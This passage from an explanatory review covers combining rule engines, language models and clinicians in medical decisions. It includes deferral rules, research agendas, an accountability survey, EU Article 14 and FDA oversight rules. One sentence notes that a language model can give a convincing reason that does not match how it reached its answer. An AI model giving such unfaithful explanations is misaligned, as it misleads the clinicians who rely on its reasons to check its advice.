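| Language model with the clinicians' rules in its instructions | 123 | 87 |
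| TRACE | 119 | 73 |

TRACE missed 28 emergencies. The model Noora Health had been using, which had only a list of danger signs, missed 64. But a model that read the rules itself, without a separate engine to apply them, did about as well as TRACE, so most of the gain came from writing down what the clinicians knew.

TRACE went into service in June 2026 and has since sorted 152,421 messages. Nurses marked 17.8% of its emergency flags as false alarms, compared with 38% in the test on stored messages. The drop is surprising because emergencies were probably rarer among the live messages, which should have made false alarms a larger share of the flags. The nurses may have left many false alarms uncorrected, and Jagga and colleagues acknowledge that nurses under time pressure make mistakes when correcting the program. The nurses reported no more missed emergencies than before, but they could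 report only those they noticed. There was no comparison group, and the team plans a randomised trial of the whole service.

Other systems have the model work through an existing clinical guideline. In *ALLMTS* (2026), a program for telephone triage, the model selects a guideline and answers its questions in order, and the first "yes" determines where the caller should go. The program was right in 95% of 566 invented scenarios, compared with 47% for a language model alone. On 50 of the scenarios, it scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94.4%. The researchers designed the scenarios to test particular guideline questions, which favours a program that uses the guidelines.

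Choosing the right guideline may be harder than following it. *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) describes a program based on 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association. In simulated conversations, it interpreted replies and moved through a flowchart correctly 99.1% of the time, but the right flowchart was among its first three choices in only 95.3% of cases. Neither test involved patients, who often leave out important facts. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), a catalogue of designs that combine rules with learned models, includes one in which rules choose each question and the model only words it, so every caller has to answer questions about emergency signs first.

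Developers also have to decide whether the model or the rules should take priority when they disagree. In *Plant Memory* (2026), a study of factory maintenance using artificial records, letting the model overrule the rules reduced correct diagnoses from 23 of 28 questions (82.1%) to 21 (75.0%). The difference is too small to mean much, but its cause is more informative. The model applied the label "preventive" literally and reclassified 99 genuine breakdowns as planned work. When the developers let it fill in only the actions and symptoms for which the rules gave no answer, it got 13 entries right and four wrong.

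### Statistical models built with experts' knowledge

*A Psychologically Informed Approach to “Actuarial” Decision Making* (2024) reviews three ways for experts to improve a statistical model. They can choose the model's features (the facts it uses), supply prior beliefs, or decide what data to collect. For example, a surgeon might suggest recording how steadily a patient walks, or ask for more records of a rare complication.

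A prior belief is a probability held before seeing the data, together with a weight. Suppose a specialist thinks that 2% of patients suffer a certain complication, and gives this belief the weight of 100 patients. The hospital's own records show three complications in 50 patients, or 6%. Combining the two gives

(2 + 3) / (100 + 50) = 3.3%

The prior keeps a small sample from having too much influence. But if the specialist is overconfident and gives the belief the weight of 1,000 patients, the result is 2.2%, and the hospital's records hardly affect it.

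Many specialists find it hard to state such numbers. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Informative Priors by Modelling Expert Decision Making*, propose inferring them from experts' decisions. Researchers have also tried taking priors from language models. *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025) applies the idea to a small dataset on glioblastoma, a brain cancer, but cites earlier work that found such priors overconfident and biased.

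In *A knowledge-based Bayesian network reveals shared prediction errors with physicians*, Uchiyama, Fujiki and colleagues (2026) tested a belief network that predicts how many months patients will live after focused radiation treatment for cancer that has spread to the brain. An algorithm proposed the arrows between the variables, a neurosurgeon corrected them, and four other physicians checked the result. The program then estimated the probabilities from the records of about 1,400 patients. It gave every possibility the same starting weight, so the experts shaped the network's structure but not its priors. Six other neurosurgeons also predicted survival for the 350 stored cases in the test.

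| Predictor | Average error, in months | Error with large misses weighted more heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Belief network | 9.0 | 14.9 |
| Six neurosurgeons | 7.2–10.6 | 13.0–14.4 |
| Random forest (a statistical model without the experts' structure) | 6.7 | 10.8 |

Uchiyama and colleagues describe the network as performing within the physicians' range, which is true of its average error, but it did worse than all six physicians on the measure that penalises large errors. The random forest was more accurate than either the network or the physicians, although its figures come from repeated tests on different subsets of the patients. The network also grouped survival times into bands, which discards information, so the result does not prove that the experts' structure caused the errors.

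The network and the neurosurgeons both failed to predict which patients would live unusually long. A program modelled on experts may repeat their mistakes, so combining its predictions with theirs may correct fewer errors.

### When to hand a case to a person

Deferral combines a program and a person by giving each case to one of them. The program should hand a case over when

program's expected loss > person's expected loss + cost of asking

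Suppose that, for a certain kind of case, the program is wrong 6% of the time and the person 3%. Each error adds a loss of 100 and each handover adds 2, in any unit that covers both harm and staff time. If the program keeps the case, the expected loss is 0.06 × 100 = 6. If it hands the case over, the expected loss is 0.03 × 100 + 2 = 5, so it should ask. If a handover adds 4 instead, the expected loss from asking is 7 and the program should decide alone. The equivalent rule in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) is that asking is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss from errors by more than the handover adds.

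The person's error rate and the cost of asking both depend on how busy the person is.

| Situation | Program keeps the case | Program hands it over | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person rested, nobody waiting | 6 | 3 + 2 = 5 | Hand over |
| Person tired and wrong 5% of the time | 6 | 5 + 2 = 7 | Keep |
| Four cases waiting, each adding 0.3 to the cost | 6 | 3 + 2 + 1.2 = 6.2 | Keep |

A program with a fixed threshold would keep handing over cases in all three situations. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built a program that tracks how many cases the person has already handled. On four collections of stored images, including slides of colon tissue, it was more accurate than methods that assume a constant human error rate. The people were simulated, and their accuracy rose briefly and then fell along a curve the researchers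 had chosen, so the experiment cannot show how fast a real pathologist tires.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model a program that considers how many cases are already waiting for an expert before it hands over another. The program counts the delay to later cases as a reason not to ask, so it must be less sure of its own answer to ask a busy expert than an idle one. In tests on stored mathematics and medical exam questions, taking the queue into account mattered when experts could not keep up. The model assumes that experts always answer correctly, which makes handing cases over look better than it would be in a hospital.

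The program must also have an accurate estimate of its own error rate, because only some errors in that estimate get corrected. If the estimate is 8% and the true rate is 4%, the program hands over too many cases, but the experts' answers soon show that the estimate is too high. If the estimate is 4% and the true rate is 6%, the program keeps cases it should hand over, which adds a loss of 1 per case. The estimate then stays wrong because the program never receives the right answers to those cases.

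Bad luck in the early cases can be enough to make a program stop asking for review too soon. A program that is wrong 6% of the time has a 29% chance of getting its first 20 reviewed cases all right (0.94²⁰). If it then estimated its error rate as zero, it would stop asking. Saketos and colleagues therefore have the program assume the lowest accuracy that is still reasonably consistent with the evidence. After 20 correct answers, an ordinary 95% limit still allows an error rate of about 14%, so a program that assumed this rate would keep asking for a while.

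Leaving the whole case to either the program or the expert can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a program that uses a patient's vital signs and an expert who can ask the patient about their history. If the vital signs narrow the answer to two possibilities and the history settles which is right, the program can still make the decision once the expert supplies that one fact.

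### How far people can inspect a combined system

Developers often justify written rules by arguing that people can inspect them, and TRACE supports this argument. One woman wrote that her blood pressure had risen to 167. The model correctly extracted severe high blood pressure, but the relevant rule covered only women in the high-risk pregnancy programme, and she was not enrolled. Once the clinicians saw this, they knew which rule to widen. With the earlier system, they would have had to read the model's reasoning and guess how to change its instructions.

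Clinicians have since added 48 rules themselves. Jagga and colleagues see it as an advantage that these additions don't require a new evaluation of the whole system. That seems too confident, since a new rule can cause false alarms. Checking for them would take little work, because staff could save the symptoms that the model extracted from old messages and rerun only the rules.

TRACE's rules are easy to read partly because each one leads directly from symptoms and circumstances to a decision, whereas many of XCON's 6,200 rules depended on one another's conclusions. Software can search a large collection of rules for contradictions, as it did for the mental-health checks, but consistent rules can still be wrong. Even a small collection needs regular maintenance. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) describes 118 rules for detecting faults in building equipment, which ten experts developed over seven years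 through 11 major updates, with a committee meeting every two weeks.

The rules also depend on the language model to supply correct facts. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) points out that a rule engine always follows the same path from the same inputs. But if a model extracts those inputs from a patient's record, its reading errors carry over into the decision. Another woman asked Noora Health what to do if an unborn baby had swelling on its lungs. The model recorded breathing difficulty as the woman's own symptom, so a correct rule classified her case as an emergency.

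Omissions are harder to notice. The rules in Gupta and colleagues' system treat any fact missing from the input as false. One sample rule offers a scan to patients who have an abnormal pancreas and no jaundice. If the model misses jaundice in the notes, the rule applies anyway, and every step in the printed explanation looks correct. A person can find the error only by checking the original text, which takes a nurse seconds for a two-line WhatsApp message but would take a physician much longer for a hospital record of several hundred pages.

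## Published research agendas and the question of who is accountable

The time a physician has to check a program's advice depends largely on how her hospital divides the work. Researchers have published several lists of questions about this division of work, including who should answer for a mistake. Most of these questions remain open, but lawmakers and regulators have already written rules on human oversight.

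### Ten questions from 2022

The review by Xiong and colleagues, engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing, ends with ten numbered questions about risky decisions. Questions 1–3 concern the organisation of the team, 4–6 the use of machines to correct human bias, and 7–10 communication and trust. In plainer words, they are:

1. Who should have authority (the person, the machine or both together), and by what criteria?
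2. How should people and machines share the work of understanding, judging and deciding, and how can the shares change with the task and the state of each?
3. Who should be accountable for the outcome, and how does the sharing of accountability affect their joint performance?
4. What are people's limitations in risky decisions, and how can researchers model them?
5. How can machines supply correct answers where people go wrong, and adapt to the person and the situation?
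6. Which measures best describe the process of deciding together?
7. How can a machine express its intentions and abilities, detect a person's intentions, and align its goals and values with the person's?
8. What behaviour reveals how a person is thinking, and how can a machine detect it?
9. How can a machine explain its rules for deciding, understand the person's rules, and intervene in an acceptable way?
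10. How can researchers model influences such as trust, and build the models into the software behind the screen?

The questions on bias are the most distinctive. People tend to stay too close to a first estimate (anchoring) and to overrate the probability of events that come easily to mind (availability). Xiong and colleagues want a machine to explain why a person's judgement is wrong when the two disagree, for instance by naming the bias or the missing information. This assumes that the machine is right. In the earlier example of a person and a slightly more accurate program with independent errors, the person was right in 12 of every 29 disagreements, so a program that attributed every disagreement to human bias would be wrong in about 41% of them.

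### Four other agendas

In 2014 the National Research Council, the operating arm of the US National Academies, published a committee's findings on how people and computers can make complex decisions together. The committee, whose task excluded recommendations, reported finding more questions than answers. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), written for the US Air Force, sets out 57 research objectives for military command.

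Two agendas from 2026 are broader. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used a series of workshops to describe six elements that designers should consider: the setting, assumptions about how people decide, the people involved, the program's abilities, the interaction and the evaluation. In *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026) sorted the failures reported in several professions into six groups, including misplaced trust, mental overload, loss of skill and unclear accountability.

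All five agendas treat the person and the program as a unit, and all except Ahmed and colleagues' include better measures of that unit's performance as a research goal. They differ on who should be in charge. The 2014 committee wanted teams in which neither side supervises the other. The 2022 committee wanted people to have authority over AI, for ethical and practical reasons, although it also found that people are poor at monitoring complex automation. It added that people cannot judge a program's recommendations independently, because those recommendations influence their judgement.

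The 2022 committee specified four conditions that a human-AI team must meet to outperform both of its members. The person must be able to predict what the AI will do, trust it to the right degree, decide accurately using its output, and control it in time. Researchers can test each condition separately. The committee also sorted its 57 research objectives by how soon researchers could reach them, but declined to rank them fully because it considered all of them important. The list is therefore little help to anyone who can afford to fund only a few.

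Each agenda also has gaps. The 2014 committee deliberately left out emotion, culture, organisational structure and authority, which excluded much of the question of accountability. Xiong and colleagues do not ask whether a team does better than its better member, or who will keep a program's knowledge up to date. Turchi and colleagues start from the finding that teams rarely beat their better member, but offer designers a vocabulary rather than predictions. Ahmed and colleagues predict that a remedy for one problem can worsen another, but leave testing this to future research.

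### Questions that a study could answer

"How should the team be organised?" cannot be answered until someone specifies the decision, the alternatives and what counts as better. Question 7 is even less precise, since a machine might share a person's goal of curing the patient but give different weight to side effects. Question 10 does not specify which influences matter. The 2014 committee's description of teams as "harmonious" is similarly vague, and no experiment could contradict Turchi and colleagues' claim that designers should consider all six elements.

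Other questions become testable once someone fills in the details. The table suggests a study for each of five.

| Question | Participants | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the division of work change during a shift? (question 2) | Radiologists reading stored mammograms for full working days | A program that hands over a fixed share of cases, or a smaller share as the reader tires | Cancers missed and healthy women recalled |
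| Does sharing accountability change decisions? (question 3) | Hospital physicians treating simulated patients | Having to justify mistakes alone, or together with the hospital and the developer | Wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected |
| Can a program correct anchoring? (question 5) | Emergency physicians reading cases with a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis | A program that lists findings the diagnosis does not explain, one that gives its own diagnosis, or none | Accuracy when the letter is right and when it is wrong |
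| Do explanations do harm when people are busy? (Ahmed and colleagues) | Hospital pharmacists checking simulated drug orders | With or without explanations, at a low or high workload | Wrong advice accepted and time per order |
| Can a less accurate program make a better partner? (Turchi and colleagues) | Dermatologists judging stored images | A program that is right 90% of the time, or one that is right 87% of the time but marks unfamiliar cases | Accuracy together, compared with the person and each program alone |

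In the anchoring study, researchers would need to report cases where the letter was wrong separately from cases where it was right. A program that made physicians doubt every first impression would improve their judgement in the first group and worsen it in the second, and the two effects could cancel out in the average.

These studies would need more participants than many earlier experiments had. Suppose that physicians who share accountability accept 40% of wrong advice and those who are solely accountable accept 30%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 360 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each physician receives six wrong recommendations, each group needs 60 physicians. If physicians who accept one wrong recommendation are somewhat more likely to accept the next (a correlation of 0.2), the number of physicians needed doubles to about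 120 per group.

### New cases and conversation

Xiong and colleagues wrote in 2021 that people and machines could not talk to each other, and cited research in which doctors handled new, complex and rare symptoms better than AI did. The National Academies' 2022 committee likewise expected AI to remain inadequate on its own in many new situations for the foreseeable future.

The claim about conversation is out of date. A physician can now describe a patient to a language model in ordinary words, ask for the reasons for its answer and object to them. This changes questions 7 and 9, because it is no longer difficult to get a machine to converse in ordinary language. MYCIN printed the rule it was applying, but a language model can produce a convincing reason that does not match how it reached its answer. Users can also fail to mention important facts, as members of the public often did when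 they consulted language models about medical problems.

Whether machines still handle new cases poorly depends on what is new about the case. Evidence now suggests that they handle rare diseases well if doctors have described them before. A program built on a language model did far better than physicians working without references on the difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*.

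A case can also be unusual because of something missing from the program's input, such as a mix-up of two blood samples. A more capable model may ask about this, but it cannot use a fact that it never receives. The 2014 National Academies committee doubted machines partly because their sensors and databases cannot supply information for every contingency. That argument has held up better than the later claims about machines' ability to reason.

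Some situations, such as an outbreak of an unknown infection, are new to everyone. Current models can reason about problems that were not in their training data, so it would be unsafe to assume that people do better. Researchers could test this by giving physicians and a model the first case reports of a disease discovered after the model's training ended.

The human difficulties have changed less. The 2022 committee expected people to keep struggling with monitoring, workload and loss of skill even as AI became more capable. The case for giving a person the final decision therefore depends less than it did on the person reasoning better than the AI, and more on what that person knows and on the wish to have someone who can answer for the outcome.

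### A survey on sharing decisions and blame

Xiong, Tsao and Ma (2024), in *Preferences for the Decision Weight and Accountability Assignment in Risky Decision-Making*, asked people how they would share decision weight and accountability with a machine. They recruited through social networks and kept 123 of the 127 questionnaires they received, discarding those that took more than 20 minutes. About half the respondents were students, and all were between 18 and 40.

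Respondents imagined making a risky decision with an intelligent machine. They divided the say in the decision, and the accountability for its result, between themselves and the machine. The description mentioned shared profits, shared losses, both or neither. The table shows the average shares people assigned to themselves.

| What the description mentioned | Men: say | Men: accountability | Women: say | Women: accountability |
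|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither profit nor loss | 64% | 53% | 64% | 57% |
| Profit only | 61% | 65% | 64% | 70% |
| Loss only | 60% | 64% | 66% | 69% |
| Both | 60% | 59% for profit, 54% for loss | 66% | 64% for profit, 60% for loss |

People wanted to lead without excluding the machine, and they accepted more than half of the accountability. They claimed about five points more responsibility for profits than for losses. Caltech's *Coming to a Consensus During Risky Decision-Making* reports that people also divide responsibility in a biased way when they share a risky decision with another person, so the bias may have little to do with machines.

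The wording of the description had a larger effect than the difference between profit and loss. Men accepted 64% of the accountability for a loss when the description mentioned only losses, but 54% when it also mentioned profits. Women's answers fell from 69% to 60%. People with settled views on blame would be unlikely to change their answers by nine or ten points because of the wording. Xiong, Tsao and Ma also report that every difference between say and accountability was statistically significant. That is hard to believe for the men's 59.9% and 59.1% in the last row, since individual answers typically lay about 16 points from the average.

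Many risky choices are also difficult to divide by percentage. If a physician with 60% of the say wants to give 10 mg of a drug and the program recommends 15 mg, a weighted average gives 12 mg. If the choice is whether to operate, 60% of the vote gives her the same power as 100%. The survey also did not have respondents work with a machine or face a real loss. It therefore provides some evidence that people want to keep control, but little about how they would share blame for a patient's death.

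### The duty of human oversight in Europe

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many medical devices and programs for emergency patient triage. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of the provision, requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

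- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

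This duty does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Systems put on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

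The regulation covers more than learned models. It lists the technologies that bodies assessing high-risk systems may specialise in, and one entry is for expert and knowledge-based systems.

The requirement to keep people aware of automation bias offers limited protection. In Skitka's laboratory experiments, students who had been warned about the bias followed fewer wrong instructions but missed just as many problems that the system failed to flag. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that accurate systems are harder to supervise, because people who trust automation more are less likely to detect its failures. If a program is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a physician reviews 40 cases a day, she will see an error about once every 25 working days. She gets little practice at spotting errors and has good reason to expect the next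 answer to be right.

Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A manufacturer could provide a clear display, a warning and a stop button without knowing whether overseers notice mistakes. The Commission must issue guidelines on this part of the Act. It could use them to ask for evidence from trials in which researchers insert known errors and count how many the overseers catch.

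### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the regulation of clinical software depends partly on whether a clinician can check its reasoning. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that a 2016 law removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. Software must meet several criteria to be exempt. One, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that it must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that fails this test can still be sold, but the FDA regulates it as a device.

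In the January 2026 version of its guidance, the FDA says software may fail the test if clinicians will use it for time-critical decisions. The law firm Covington's summary, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that the agency did not explain which decisions count as time-critical. The agency will also consider how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review.

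The result can be uncertain, as it is for MYCIN. A physician could display MYCIN's rules and object to any of them, which seems to be what the test requires. But meningitis can kill within hours, so the FDA might decide that she had no time to review the rules. A language model raises a different difficulty. Even if it displays the passages behind its advice, she cannot inspect how it weighed them.

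The FDA recognises that a person may have too little time to check a recommendation, which Article 14 does not mention directly. But the FDA's test depends on how the manufacturer intends people to use the software. A program could pass because its screen lists every reason for a recommendation, and then be used in a clinic where physicians have 20 seconds to read the screen.

### Answering for a decision that one could not check

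Holding a person responsible for accepting bad advice seems fair only if she could have done otherwise. She needs enough time to check the advice, some information besides the program's own output, and the authority to reject it. The crews of the Patriot batteries in Iraq had the authority, but they had only about a minute to decide and often too little information. Blaming them for trusting the software would hold them responsible for other people's choices about its design, their training and their communications.

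A hospital can create the same situation without an emergency. Suppose a physician receives 60 recommendations a day, and each takes three minutes to check. Checking them all would take three hours, but her schedule allows 30 minutes, so she can check only ten. If one of the other 50 harms a patient, the hospital may point out that she approved it, but the hospital also decided that she would approve most recommendations unchecked.

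One argument for blaming the physician anyway is that people take more care when they know they will have to answer for the result. The laboratory evidence for this is mixed. Holding people accountable reduced errors among students, but not measurably among professional pilots. Taking more care also would not give the physician two and a half more hours, and the threat of blame might lead her to reject advice she cannot check, including good advice.

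Another argument for blaming the physician is that if everyone involved shares responsibility, nobody may accept it. Ahmed and colleagues call this an accountability gap, and warn that people under pressure may leave moral decisions to a system that appears objective. Injured patients have a reasonable claim to an explanation and to compensation. But a hospital or manufacturer can pay compensation without anyone proving that the physician was at fault, so this argument does not justify blaming her.

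It is fairer to divide accountability according to what each party could control. The developer can measure how often the program is wrong and disclose where it is weak. The hospital decides how many cases physicians handle and whether they can see the original records. A physician can reasonably be held accountable for how she used the time and information she had, including whether she ignored a sound warning for no good reason. A pilot who receives a collision warning has an even narrower duty, and if he follows the instruction correctly, he should not be held accountable for a fault in the equipment.

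*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American health care provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of devices based on generative AI, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an obvious interest in moving responsibility away from their members, but their argument is persuasive about a program's error rate, because a single clinic sees too few cases to measure it. The argument is weaker when the program gives good advice and the clinician does not follow it, or when nobody enters a fact the clinician knew.

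To divide responsibility in this way after an accident, investigators need to know what each party did. Turchi and colleagues want systems to record who contributed what to a decision. To judge the physician fairly, investigators would also need a record of what the program displayed, how long she had to read it, which other information she could open and how many other cases were waiting. Hospital alert logs usually contain too little information to determine whether she had a real chance to notice the mistake.
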